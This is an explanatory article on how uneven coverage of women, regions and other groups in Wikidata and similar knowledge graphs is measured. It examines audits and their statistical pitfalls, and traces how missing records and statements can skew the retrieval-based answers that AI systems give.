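# How Skewed Entity Coverage in Knowledge Graphs Can Pass into AI Systems

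## What a knowledge graph is and how AI systems draw on one

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as those between a person and an employer, a book and its author, or a city and its country. Google popularised the name in 2012, when it added such a graph to its search engine so that people could search for "things, not strings" (Kraft, 2025, *On Knowledge in AI*). Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa have used Wikidata, the largest free knowledge graph, to answer questions. AI developers also use knowledge graphs to supply chatbots with facts, train models and write the questions that test them.

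Wikidata has records for millions of people, but its coverage leans towards men and towards Europe and North America. An AI system that relies on it may therefore serve some groups worse than others. It is hard to establish whether that happens, and through which part of the system, because the language models inside most of these systems also learn from books and web pages with similar gaps.

### The parts of a record

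An entity is anything with its own record in the graph. Wikidata calls entities "items". Odell, Lemus-Rojas and Brys, in *Wikidata Data Model*, use Marie Curie's record as an example. It has an identifier (Q7186) that is the same in every language, a label ("Marie Curie"), a short description ("Polish-French physicist and chemist") and any alternative names. Two records may share a label, but not both a label and a description, so a reader can tell namesakes apart.

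A knowledge graph stores each fact as a statement, also commonly called a triple because it has three parts: a subject (Marie Curie), a relation, which Wikidata calls a property (award received, P166), and an object (Nobel Prize in Physics, Q38104). The prize has its own record with its own statements, and these links between records make the collection a graph. Editors can add qualifiers to a statement, in this case the date of the award, the other winners and the prize money. They can also cite sources, which is important because Wikidata allows conflicting statements to coexist.

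Anyone can create an item, but a new property must first pass a public proposal and discussion. As a result, there were only 9,953 properties in April 2022, compared with more than 97 million items.

### Who writes the graphs

Volunteers write Wikidata with much help from automated programs called bots. It had about 25,000 active users and 313 approved bots around October 2025, according to the University of Edinburgh's *What is Wikidata?* Wikidata is a sister project of Wikipedia, under the same foundation. Wikipedia consists of prose articles written separately in each language, while Wikidata holds one set of records for all languages. Wikidata also connects the articles on the same subject and supplies some of the data in their fact boxes. According to the project page *WikiProject Women in Red/Metrics/Wikidata*, no automatic process creates a Wikidata record for a new Wikipedia article,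 so someone has to add it by hand or run a bot.

Other graphs share much of this material. DBpedia extracts its facts from Wikipedia's fact boxes. YAGO, a research graph, also began with Wikipedia and now draws on Wikidata. Researchers still run experiments on datasets taken from Freebase, which Google bought and later closed in favour of Wikidata. Google's own Knowledge Graph is far larger (500 billion facts about 5 billion entities by May 2020), but Google has not documented how it works, and outsiders cannot download it to count who is in it. Nearly all the evidence on skew therefore comes from the open graphs.

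Kraft and Usbeck's *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022) surveys 18 peer-reviewed papers, published from 2010 onwards, on how social bias gets into knowledge graphs and where it goes afterwards. Some of the bias starts with the contributors, most of whom are white men according to the survey, which bases this on Wikipedia's own articles about its biases. Some comes from the graph's rules, because designers decide which relations exist and, for instance, how many spouses a person may have. The software that extracts facts from text adds more. In one experiment the survey covers, Mehrabi and colleagues put men's and women's names from 139 years of census data into template sentences and ran a name-recognition program on them. The program made more errors on the women's names. When a graph's builders rely on such a program, a name it misses may never be added to the graph.

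### Three kinds of gap

A person can be missing from the graph entirely. Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, matched a list of 112 Black scientists against Wikidata. Harold Amos, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Harold Amos*, had a record, Q5659918, but Earl S. Bell did not. A program that looked Bell up at the time would have found no facts about him and no identifier to attach any to. Someone may have added him since. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, decline to name incomplete records because readers kept filling in the ones named in their earlier papers.

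A person may also have a record that lacks the needed statement. If the record for Amos did not contain (Harold Amos, occupation, microbiologist), a search for microbiologists would miss him just as if he had no record. Some of these omissions are deliberate. *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing*, a guide for librarians, advises editors to think carefully before they state the gender of a living person, because the data may be used in ways nobody expected.

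The last kind of gap is in language coverage. Identifiers and statements are shared across languages, but contributors enter labels and descriptions separately for each language, according to Wikidata's help pages. A record may therefore have an English label but no Bengali one. Visitors can set the site to fall back on another language, an option described in Wikidata's FAQ, but a program that searches only Bengali labels will not find the record.

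Razniewski and colleagues give a measure that fits missing entities and missing statements alike. They imagine an ideal graph, *Kⁱ*, that contains every true statement in some domain, and compare the real graph *K* with it. For any query σ, such as "all awards won by Marie Curie", recall is the number of matching statements in the real graph divided by the number in the ideal one:

recall = |σ(*K*)| / |σ(*Kⁱ*)|

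In the worked example, Curie won 37 awards and the sample graph lists two of them, so recall is 2/37, or about 5.4%. Coverage skew is a difference in recall between groups. For example, the graph might include a larger share of the men who belong in it than of the women, or a larger share of the facts about men than of the facts about women.

Coverage is hard to measure when the full population is hard to define. UN member states are easy to count, but a count of scientists could include everyone with a doctorate or only those with a research post. For this reason, Razniewski and colleagues consider only classes with clear boundaries. "People who deserve a record" has no such boundary, and any figure for skew depends on the comparison population the researcher picks.

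Coverage skew is also different from stereotyped or offensive content. A graph could cover two religions equally well and still describe one of them in offensive terms. Kraft and Usbeck report a similar case in ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense associations rather than biographies. A classifier that rated the tone of its statements put several entities related to Islam at the negative end, while results for Christian and Hindu entities were more mixed. Adding records would not fix that problem, just as rewording statements would not fill a coverage gap like Earl S. Bell's.

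### Why absence does not mean "no"

If a knowledge graph lacks a statement, the statement may be false, or it may be true but no editor has added it. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from a database is treated as false. This works for a company's staff list, which should contain every employee. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false, so the correct answer is "unknown". *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a graph with 500 of Bob Dylan's songs and 1,000 artists who covered him. Even that graph does not justify answering "no" when someone asks whether he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. Most large graphs built from the web use the open-world assumption because nobody expects them to be complete.

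Software that treats every missing fact as unknown can never answer "no". If asked for the Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens, it has to return an empty list, because US citizenship might be missing from any winner's record. Engineers therefore compromise by using the partial completeness assumption, under which a program that finds at least one object for a given subject and relation treats the list as complete, and one that finds none assumes nothing. Razniewski and colleagues report that this assumption often holds in practice, but their sample record for Curie shows how it can fail. The record lists her Polish citizenship and omits her Russian and French citizenships, so a program using the assumption would deny that she was ever a French citizen.

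When software treats statements missing from a knowledge graph as false, the errors are hard to spot. It will answer "no" to "Does Harvard have a physics department?" if the graph lacks that statement. If Geoffrey Marcy is missing from the graph, the program may name another astronomer when asked who discovered the most planets. Counts come out too low but look as authoritative as correct ones. A similar problem arises in machine learning. Models that learn to judge statements need false examples as well as true ones, and developers often create the false ones by scrambling true statements. Some of these supposedly false examples may be true statements that the graph lacks.

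If skewed coverage means the graph misses members of one group more often, that group gets more of the false "no"s. Human readers can make the same mistake. Zhang and Terveen (2021) point out that a person must be notable to get a Wikidata record, so readers may assume that a woman without one was not notable, and misjudge how many notable women there have been.

### Four routes into an AI system

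Developers use knowledge graphs mainly for accuracy. A language model produces likely words, which can be wrong. In AIhub's *The lifecycle of “facts”* (2022), an interview about the survey, Kraft gives the example "Barack Obama's wife Hillary", which is statistically plausible but false. The triple (Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama) can correct it. Graph facts reach AI systems by four routes.

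- Retrieval at answer time. The system matches the names in a question to records in the graph, a step called entity linking, then fetches statements and hands them to a language model as evidence. Wikidata has had a search service meant for such systems since October 2025.
- Graph embeddings. A training procedure gives every entity and relation a list of numbers, chosen so that likely statements score higher than unlikely ones. Developers use the scores to guess statements that the graph lacks, which is called link prediction, or feed the numbers into other models.
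- Facts as training text. Developers turn statements into sentences, or work them into training in some other way, so that a language model absorbs them. The result is a knowledge-enhanced language model, and Kraft finds a common assumption in the field that it will be less biased as well as more accurate.
- Generated tasks and tests. A program turns statements into questions whose answers it already has, and developers use these to train models or to grade them. Someone without a record cannot be the subject of such a question.

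### What a claim of propagation must show

Propagation means a difference in an AI system's output that arises because its graph was skewed, and that would shrink if the graph were balanced. Anyone who claims to have found it has to show four things:

1. The graph is skewed, relative to a stated comparison population.
2. The system uses the graph, either while it answers or at some point in its training.
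3. The system's output differs by group, for example in how often it answers correctly about women and about men.
4. The graph causes that difference, and not some source that the graph and the system have in common, such as web text or the historical record.

Finding the same skew in a knowledge graph and in an AI system's output does not show that one caused the other. Wikidata's editors draw on the same books, newspapers and Wikipedia articles that language models learn from, so the graph and a model can share a skew without either having influenced the other. History alone can also produce the pattern. Kraft and Usbeck use the example of US presidents. A graph that contains only men in that office is accurate, but a model that infers from it that no woman can become president is wrong. A model that had never used the graph could draw the same inference from a century of newspapers.

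Their survey concludes that biases in graphs carry over into embeddings and then into the tasks that use them. The evidence comes largely from separate studies of individual steps in this process, and most of the work on embeddings concerns binary gender and occupation. The survey acknowledges that researchers seldom separate the bias already in the data from the bias that the algorithm adds. Only one of the 18 papers, by Bourli and Pitoura, compared a model's bias with the frequencies in the original graph. The few studies that rebalanced a graph and retrained a model on it got inconsistent results.

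Still, changing only the graph is the right kind of experiment. This is fairly easy with retrieval, because an experimenter can add or delete a record and ask the same model the same question again. If the graph was used in training, the comparison requires training a second model in the same way on a different version of the graph.

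## Which groups are missing from Wikidata, and how that is measured

Nobody has a list of everyone who belongs in Wikidata, so researchers cannot calculate recall for women and for men and compare the two. They compare shares instead. The disparity ratio is a group's share of the people in the graph divided by its share of a comparison population:

disparity ratio = (group's share of the graph) / (group's share of the comparison population)

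A ratio of 1 means the group is as common in the graph as in the comparison population, and 0.5 means it is half as common. If the comparison population were exactly the people who belong in the graph, the ratio would equal the group's recall divided by the recall for everyone. But researchers often use the world population, which includes billions of people who would never qualify for a Wikidata entry.

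### Kronk's audit

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) compares the records of 6,505,428 people, downloaded in August 2026, with world figures for gender, citizenship, birthplace and other traits. Women made up 28.71% of the people with a stated gender but make up about half of the world's population. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of 0.57 (28.71 / 50). Some of the paper's other ratios don't match the shares it reports, so the table gives recalculated ratios.

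| Group | Share in Wikidata | Share of world population | Ratio from these shares | Ratio Kronk gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28.71% of people with a stated gender | 50% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Citizens of Western Europe and North America | about 53% of citizenship statements | 14% | 3.8 | 5.50 |
| People with urban birthplaces | 97.52% of classified birthplaces | 72.6% | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| People with rural birthplaces | 2.48% of classified birthplaces | 27.4% | 0.09 | 0.07 |

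Kronk calls a disparity severe if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2, and both corrected figures are still severe. The citizenship figure has other problems. Kronk would have had to divide by 9.6% instead of 14% to get 5.50, perhaps because the two numbers come from different lists of countries. The 53% is also a share of statements, not people. Kronk found 5,178,210 citizenship statements for 2,489,203 people, about two each, so people with several citizenships count more than once.

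The rural figure is even less reliable. Kronk used coordinates to place each birthplace on a map of urban and rural areas, but could not classify the birthplaces of 508,270 people, in many cases because the place had no coordinates. Villages probably lack coordinates more often than cities do, and Kronk recommends that editors add them for small towns and villages. If all 508,270 people came from the countryside, the rural share would be 23.6% and the ratio 0.86. If they all came from cities, the share would be 1.9% and the ratio 0.07, which is Kronk's figure. That range is too wide to be of much use. The map also shows places as they are now, so a village that a city has since absorbed counts as urban.

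Kronk also gives a ratio of 0.11 for women from outside Western Europe and North America, which looks too low. People from outside those regions have 47% of the citizenship statements. If women were as common among them as among everyone with a stated gender, the ratio would be about 0.31. A ratio of 0.11 would mean that only one in ten people from outside those regions was a woman. Kronk may have divided by all 6.5 million records, including the 62% with no citizenship statement, which gives about 0.12.

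### Whether the audit covers everyone

Kronk's query probably skipped people without an English label, since every record in the data has one and Wikidata does not require it. That would leave out about four in ten of the people in Wikidata. Martel and Villeneuve, in *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources*, count more than 10 million people there, and Stranisci, Lai and colleagues, in *WikiBias*, extracted 10.8 million from a full copy. It is hard to guess whether including the missing people would raise or lower the ratios, since they could be, for example, Chinese officials or minor German professors.

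The restriction also affects Kronk's figures for other languages. In the sample, 68.2% of people have a German label, 41.5% a Chinese one, 18.2% a Hindi one and 5.1% a Swahili one. These shares cover only people who also have an English label, so someone with only a Bengali label would not appear in the sample.

Kronk reports a higher share of women (28.71%) than other studies do, mostly because the studies divide by different totals. Recalculated over all records, Kronk's figure falls to 23.0%. Martel and Villeneuve found that women were 20.9% of all the people in Wikidata in June 2024 and men were 60.3%. Nearly all the others had no stated gender, and excluding them raises the share of women to 25.7%. In *Quantifying the Gap*, Zhang and Terveen (2021) put the share below 22% in October 2019.

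That still leaves a difference of two or three percentage points between 2024 and 2026. Growth alone is unlikely to explain it, because editors would have had to record the gender of about 340,000 more women in two years without recording it for any more men. The restriction to English labels is a more likely explanation.

### Race and citizenship

Shaik and colleagues, who looked for 112 Black scientists in Wikidata, also measured race and citizenship across the graph. They sorted the 50 most common ethnic groups in Wikidata by hand into seven races, then sorted the 50 most common countries of citizenship into regions. The ratios below are calculated from the shares they found.

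| Group | Share in Wikidata | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37.63% | 17.80% | 2.1 |
| Asian | 39.35% | 31.14% | 1.3 |
| Black | 18.60% | 14.83% | 1.3 |
| Indigenous to America | 0.82% | 3.71% | 0.22 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.37% | 24.57% | 0.10 |
| Citizens of Europe | 57.10% | 8.80% | 6.5 |
| Citizens of North America | 16.47% | 5.45% | 3.0 |
| Citizens of South America | 3.62% | 7.38% | 0.49 |
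| Citizens of the Middle East | 1.97% | 5.55% | 0.35 |
| Citizens of Asia | 18.06% | 55.26% | 0.33 |
| Citizens of Africa | 0.00% | 11.90% | 0 |

Shaik and colleagues conclude that Wikidata over-represents white people and under-represents all other races. But in their own figures, Black and Asian people are both above their share of the world's population. The ratio for Middle Eastern people is also doubtful, because they put the Middle East at 24.57% of the world's population by race but only 5.55% by citizenship.

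The race figures have a more basic weakness, because editors rarely state anyone's ethnicity. Kronk found it for 78,065 people, or 1.2%. The most common groups were African American (22.4%), Han Chinese (18.2%) and Ashkenazi Jewish (14.1%), which suggests that editors state ethnicity mainly when they think it is noteworthy. An editor has little reason, for example, to add "Japanese" as the ethnicity of a chemist in Kyoto. This could explain why 83.95% of scientists with a stated ethnicity were white and only 1.10% were Asian, even though Wikidata has many Japanese and Chinese scientists.

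Citizenship is a better measure because many more records have it, but the figure of zero for Africa is almost certainly an artefact. If no African country was among the 50 most common, every African in Wikidata was left out of the count. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) reports 1,822 writers with Nigerian citizenship in Wikidata. Shaik and colleagues say that the top 50 categories covered about 90% of the results in their queries on ethnicity. If that also holds for countries, Africans could be at most a tenth of the total, which is still less than their 11.90% share of the world's population.

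The comparison also sets people in Wikidata, who include Roman senators and Victorian engineers, against people alive today. Europe had a much larger share of the world's population in 1900 than it has now, so accounting for when people lived would lower the European ratio. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest leaving out everyone with a recorded date of death. Kronk's audit, five years later, has the same flaw.

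Kronk's share for Western Europe and North America (53%) is well below the 73.6% that Shaik and colleagues found for Europe and North America together. The gap need not mean that Wikidata became more balanced, because Shaik and colleagues counted all of Europe and used a cut-off that removed the less common countries from the total, which raised the share of the rest. Yet their world figure for all of Europe and North America is 14.25%, almost the same as Kronk's 14% for a supposedly smaller region. If Kronk's 14% includes Eastern Europe and the 53% does not, the true ratio is higher than 3.8.

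### What missing statements do to the figures

An audit can only sort people by traits that editors have entered. Of the 5,477,414 people in Wikidata in October 2019, Zhang and Terveen found that 54% lacked at least one of four basic statements: gender, occupation, date of birth and citizenship. Whether this distorts an audit depends on why the statements are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

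- Missing completely at random: the chance that a value is missing has nothing to do with the person. The records that have it are then a fair sample of the rest.
- Missing at random: the chance depends only on things the data do record. For example, gender might be missing more often from people with few Wikipedia articles, but equally often for men and women with the same number of articles. An analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to the under-recorded kinds of people.
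- Missing not at random: the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after taking everything else in the data into account. No reweighting of the recorded cases can fix this without outside information.

Kronk tested seven properties and ruled out the first case for all of them. Kronk then checked 200,000 records to see whether facts such as gender, birth after 1900 and the number of Wikipedia articles predicted which statements were missing. The results suggested that gender, citizenship, birthplace, language and occupation are missing at random, while ethnicity and sexual orientation are not. Kronk concedes that no such test can settle the matter, because that would require the missing values.

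Estimates of how well Wikidata covers people who are not heterosexual can depend heavily on how missing data is treated. Only 15,240 people in the sample have a stated sexual orientation, and 75.5% of them are not heterosexual. That is 6.3 times Kronk's comparison figure of about 12%, which comes from two international surveys by the polling company Ipsos. When Kronk instead assumes that everyone without a statement is heterosexual, the ratio falls below 0.02, and the group looks almost absent rather than heavily over-represented.

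Missing values matter less for gender and citizenship. Women would make up 23.0% of Kronk's sample if everyone without a stated gender were a man, and 42.8% if everyone without one were a woman, which is still less than half. If the shares of statements roughly match the shares of people, citizens of Western Europe and North America make up between 20% and 82% of the sample, and even 20% is more than their 14% share of the world's population. The missing values therefore don't change the direction of either skew, at least for people with an English label, but they leave its size uncertain. For ethnicity, 98.8% of records are blank, so limits calculated this way are too wide to be useful.

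Some groups have almost no missing statements for gender, citizenship or birthplace. Of the more than 4,300 people covered by *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026), all but one have a stated gender, 99.6% have a citizenship and 99.5% have a birthplace. In Kronk's sample, the figures are 80%, 38% and 36%. An audit by citizenship therefore counts nearly every German parliamentarian but misses many people with less complete records. It would not count a Nigerian writer with no citizenship statement as Nigerian, so a low ratio for Nigeria could mean that people are missing, that statements are missing, or both.

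Bulk imports may create the opposite problem, making a group look more common in Wikidata than it is. In Kronk's sample, Czech is listed for 7.4% of the people with a stated language, but only about 0.15% of the world speaks it, a ratio of about 49. Kronk does not explain this, but an import from a single Czech catalogue could produce that ratio even if Czechs are not overrepresented nearly that much in Wikidata as a whole.

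### Choosing the comparison population

Even with complete records, researchers would disagree about what a proportionate graph looks like. The simplest benchmark is world population, by which any departure from 50% women counts as a disparity. That makes little sense for some groups, such as Catholic priests. Kronk found that 0.00% of those in Wikidata are women, which reflects the Church's refusal to ordain women. Comparing Wikidata with the members of each profession avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for the barriers that kept women out of the profession, or for the fact that Wikidata is meant to cover only notable chemists, for example, rather than all chemists. *Monitoring the Gender Gap with Wikidata Human Gender Indicators* (2016) used several benchmarks, including the world's historical population, international indices of gender inequality and US data on occupations.

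In *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, Koren (2025) argues that the right share of women depends on how strict the standard of notability is. A list of the 50 most influential people in history would contain few women, because most societies kept women out of power, while a list of everyone who ever lived would be about half women. Koren tested this on lists of essential topics that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain. Women were 5.4% of the 203 people on a short list, 10.2% of the 1,955 on a longer one and 16.8% of the 14,645 on the longest.

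Koren then extended the trend by guesswork to larger numbers of biographies, estimating 25% women among about a million and 30% among about 12 million. By that estimate, English Wikipedia, with about 2 million biographies, should have slightly more than 25% women, but it has 19% or 20%. Wikidata has more than 10 million people, and its share of women is 25.7%. Dividing that share by Koren's 30% gives a ratio of 0.86, while dividing it by women's share of the world population gives 0.51.

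Koren rightly describes the extrapolation as "rather pseudo-scientific". The longest list has fewer than 15,000 people, and the data don't determine the shape of the curve between that size and the 117 billion people who have ever lived. The lists also come from Wikipedia's volunteers, so any bias in their idea of who matters is built into the standard. But the main point is sound. The expected share of women rises as a reference work admits more people, and a fixed target of 50% doesn't account for that.

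Wikidata looks less skewed when compared with other reference works. Martel and Villeneuve compared it with 80 encyclopedias, biographical dictionaries and databases that have at least 1,000 entries each. Women were 14.4% of the biographies in these works overall, with 11% in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, 3% in the *Biographical Directory of the United States Congress* and 27% in the *Dictionary of New Zealand Biography*. Wikidata's share is 25.7%, or 1.8 times the overall figure. A ratio above 1 means only that Wikidata is less skewed than these works, which are themselves skewed. In *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques* (2026), Martel and Villeneuve later extended the count to 101 works and found 11.2%. Both counts include only entries linked to Wikidata, so they may misstate the share in works with few links.

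Wikidata's coverage can also be measured against what readers look up. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on gaps in Wikidata, including a 2022 study by Abián, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl that compared its content with users' information needs. That study attributed the gender gap to society or to Wikidata's sources, not to its editors. But it found that the gap by country of citizenship was larger than readers' interests would suggest.

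Reader demand is arguably the most relevant standard for a system that answers questions about named people, since a missing record causes no error until someone asks about that person. It works less well for requests such as "list some microbiologists", because users cannot ask for people they have never heard of. Readers' interests also depend on which people existing reference works have made famous.

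Depending on the standard of comparison, women in Wikidata have half their expected share, most of it, or nearly twice it. The skew towards Europe and North America depends less on the standard, because it appears whether coverage is compared with world population or with what readers look up.

### Whether editors or the outside world cause the gender gap

Zhang and Terveen asked whether Wikidata's editors add to the gender gap or only reproduce an existing one. For each profession, they needed two measures from outside Wikidata: the share of women among its workers and among its notable members. They used US labour statistics for the first and the winners of professional societies' awards since 1980 for the second. They took the awards to show whom a profession considers notable, without claiming that the awards were fair.

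To match these sources, the study limited its Wikidata sample to US citizens born since 1950 whose records had all four basic statements, which left 141,562 people. Few of Wikidata's occupations corresponded to a single category in the labour statistics, so it used five that did: chemists, psychologists, sociologists, computer scientists and economists.

In these professions, women's share in Wikidata was well below their share of the workforce but close to their share of the awards (the difference from the awards was not statistically significant, p = 0.414). The study also checked whether each award winner had a Wikidata record. Coverage ranged from about 40% of the chemists to more than 90% of the economists, but it did not differ significantly between women and men in any field. In four of the five fields, a slightly higher proportion of women than men had records.

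Zhang and Terveen found a different pattern when they looked at which professions Wikidata covers. Four of the most common occupations were in male-dominated team sports: American football (99.83% men), baseball (99.78%), basketball (86.98%) and association football (85.54%). These four sports accounted for nearly 46% of the records for people born between 1986 and 1990. By contrast, actors were 51.12% men and singers 54.41%. Zhang and Terveen conclude that editors contribute to the gender gap by covering male-dominated sports so heavily, but not by overlooking women within a given profession.

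The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. The comparison with award winners has only five data points, one per profession, so it could easily miss a real difference. The paper argues that the test was sensitive enough because the two sets of shares rise and fall together across professions. All five professions are academic and all the people are American, so the result may not hold for Indian novelists, for example. It also shows only that Wikidata follows the awards. If a society overlooks deserving women, Wikidata does too, and the study attributes that bias to the world rather than to Wikidata.

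### How full the records are

Women's records in Wikidata are about as full as men's. In the same five professions, Zhang and Terveen found an average of 18.35 statements per record for women and 19.74 for men. The numbers of labels, descriptions and edits did not differ significantly, and neither did an automated score of overall quality. The gender gap in these professions therefore comes mostly from women who are missing from Wikidata.

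Wikidata's coverage differs by country in both the number of people listed and the number of statements about them. Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Understanding Structured Knowledge Production*, compared Germany and Vietnam, which they chose for their similar population sizes. Wikidata had 290,750 people with German citizenship and 4,744 with Vietnamese citizenship, a ratio of 61 to 1. The Vietnamese records were also less detailed.

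| Average per record | German | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in different languages | 23.31 | 10.76 |
| Descriptions in different languages | 14.45 | 9.02 |
| Statements | 20.88 | 13.03 |
| Links to Wikipedia and its sister projects | 2.47 | 2.97 |
| Edits by people | 37.59 | 28.28 |
| Edits by bots | 36.31 | 15.97 |

The Vietnamese records have slightly more links to Wikipedia and its sister projects, although Ma and Zhang consider the difference negligible. One possible reason is that bulk imports added many Germans who had no Wikipedia article, while Vietnamese people more often needed one to be added. Bots account for about two thirds of the difference in edits between the two countries, which fits this explanation. Ma and Zhang could count only people with a citizenship statement, so the averages may leave out the sparsest records in both countries.

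Nwachukwu and colleagues compared records of British and Nigerian writers by citizenship and gender. They scored each record on six features, including how specific its statements are, how many have sources and how many languages it covers, and grouped similar records. The group with the poorest records contained 80% of the Nigerian men and 66% of the Nigerian women, but only about a third of the British writers of either sex. The group with the richest records contained 24% of the British men, 15% of the British women and 1% of the Nigerians.

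Citizenship made far more difference than gender, and the gender gap did not always favour men. Women make up 23% of Nigerian writers in Wikidata and 37% of British ones, but the Nigerian women's records have slightly better sources than the Nigerian men's. The paper suggests that campaigns to improve coverage of women may have reached them. A group can therefore do poorly on a count of people but well on a measure of how full their records are.

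### Where the skew comes from

Nwachukwu and colleagues list three possible causes for a thin record: editors gave it little attention, few sources exist, or Wikidata's categories do not suit the person. Their scores cannot be used to distinguish these causes. Other studies offer some evidence on each, mostly circumstantial.

Editors tend to work on what interests them, and some groups of editors are much larger than others. Ma and Zhang found 3,419 Wikidata editors who said they knew German and only 90 who said they knew Vietnamese. Much of Wikidata's material comes from Wikipedia, where about 13% of editors are women, according to a 2023 survey that Martel and Villeneuve cite. Bots can multiply the effect of one person's choices, because whoever runs a bot decides which database it imports.

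Wikidata's rules on sources also favour people about whom others have already written, because it accepts people whom editors can describe from "serious and publicly available references". *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing* gives the example of Donna Strickland, a physicist who had no article on English Wikipedia until after she won a Nobel Prize. Martel and Villeneuve see a paradox in Wikipedia's bans on unsourced claims and original research. The bans are meant to keep out individual editors' biases, but they also keep out women whom earlier historians ignored, even when editors know about the problem and want to fix it.

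Shaik and colleagues suggest that some people practise science in ways that do not match European ideas of the profession, so nobody records them as scientists. They give no data on how often this happens.

Scarce sources cannot explain every gap in Wikidata. Ripoll and colleagues describe a study in which Western artists had about four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks had nine times as many as non-Western artworks. They attribute the difference to Wikidata itself rather than to the number or notability of the artists. Editors could correct that kind of gap with existing sources, but where nobody has written about a person, someone would first have to research that person and publish the work elsewhere.

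## How missing people and facts affect retrieval from a graph

In one form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches facts from a graph for a language model to use in its answer. The slide presentation *The Wikidata open source knowledge graph semantic search and AI* uses the example "Who is Maya Angelou's spouse?" A search returns the Wikidata records of Angelou (Q19526) and Paul du Feu (Q97516507), and the model receives both with the question.

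This works because both people have records. If either record were missing or incomplete, the system might give a wrong answer or none, depending on which step the gap affected.

### From a question to an answer

The system must first find Angelou's record. If no record's label matches the name in the question, an entity linker can report that. Vector search instead turns the question and every record into lists of numbers (vectors), which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. It then returns the records whose vectors are closest to the question's. Some record is always the closest, so a vector search for a person without a record will usually return somebody else.

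Entity linkers can also return the wrong person. Shaik and colleagues could not find the scientist Earl S. Bell in Wikidata. Given his name, a poor linker might choose Earl Bell, the American pole vaulter. More context could not lead it to the right record, because Wikidata had none for the scientist.

Even when two subjects with the same name both have records, linkers tend to pick the better-known one. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, tested this with 904 groups of Wikipedia articles whose subjects share a name, such as Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the scientist. They took short passages about each subject from other websites and had eight linking systems identify the subject being named. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's answers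 that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. On the lesser-known subjects, the best system scored 0.35 out of 1. Two human annotators averaged about 0.95 on a sample of the passages, for both better-known and lesser-known subjects.

The systems did much better on obscure subjects with unambiguous names, so obscurity alone did not explain their errors. Provatorova and colleagues put the ambiguous names into sentences that gave no clue about which subject was meant, to find each system's default answer. Most errors on lesser-known subjects matched that default, so the systems were largely not using the context.

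The test covered places and television series as well as people, and it did not compare demographic groups. But it measured how well known a subject was by counting links from other Wikipedia articles. If a group has fewer and shorter articles, its members will probably be the lesser-known namesakes more often. The risk may be greater where many people share a few surnames, as in Vietnam. The systems tested predate current language models, which are much better at using context, so the error rates are probably lower now.

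Once the system has the right record, it has to choose which statements to use, which for Angelou means finding the one that names her spouse. Wikidata normally stores a spouse as a link to another record, so an editor would have to create a record for du Feu before adding him to Angelou's. A person who is missing from the graph can therefore leave gaps in the records of relatives, colleagues and students. Systems that rank records by how well their text matches the question may also put a short record below a longer one, because the short record has fewer words that could match.

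The retrieved statements then go into the prompt, which has limited space. Models can overlook evidence in a long prompt, depending on where it appears. *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) reports that many failures in long graph searches come from how the model handles retrieved evidence rather than from missing knowledge. A model can therefore answer incorrectly even when the record is complete.

If the prompt lacks the needed fact, the model can reply that the answer is unavailable, answer from what it learned in training, or choose a plausible name from the available evidence. Relying on training may work well for Angelou, because people have written a great deal about her, but it is less likely to work for someone who is missing from Wikidata because few sources about them exist.

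### How gaps add up in a list

When a question asks for a list, users may not notice who is missing. As an invented example, suppose someone asks for microbiologists, and 1,000 men and 500 women qualify. The graph has records for 80% of the men and 50% of the women. Of those records, 90% of the men's and 70% of the women's state the person's occupation.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
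| People who qualify | 1,000 | 500 | 33.3% |
| People with a record | 800 | 250 | 23.8% |
| People whose record states the occupation | 720 | 175 | 19.6% |

A search for everyone with the occupation "microbiologist" would return 895 people, of whom 19.6% are women. In general, if *W* women and *M* men qualify, *r* is the share of a group with a record, and *s* is the share of those records with the needed statement:

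women's share of results = *W* *r*<sub>W</sub> *s*<sub>W</sub> / (*W* *r*<sub>W</sub> *s*<sub>W</sub> + *M* *r*<sub>M</sub> *s*<sub>M</sub>)

It is easier to see how the gaps combine by calculating the number of women per man:

women per man in results = (*W*/*M*) × (*r*<sub>W</sub>/*r*<sub>M</sub>) × (*s*<sub>W</sub>/*s*<sub>M</sub>) = 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.778 = 0.243

Each further requirement multiplies the result by another ratio. For example, a search for microbiologists born in Brazil also leaves out anyone whose record has no birthplace. If a requirement excludes the same proportion of each group, its ratio is 1, and it shortens the list without changing the balance between groups.

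By the same formula, adding the missing occupations to existing records would raise women's share from 19.6% to 23.8%. Creating the missing records would raise it to 28.0%, if the new records included occupations as often as the existing ones do.

In Wikidata, the relative size of the two gaps depends on the group. Zhang and Terveen found that women's records in five professions were about as full as men's, so the ratio for missing statements may be close to 1 in those professions. Vietnamese people have fewer and less detailed records than Germans, so both ratios are probably below 1.

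Many systems also cut off long lists. If a system chose ten of the 895 people at random, it would show about two women on average, compared with three or four if it drew from everyone who qualifies. The chance of showing no women would be 11% instead of 2%. But systems rarely choose at random. If they ranked the people with the most Wikipedia articles or the longest records first, groups with less coverage would lose more places.

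### Wikidata's search service for AI systems

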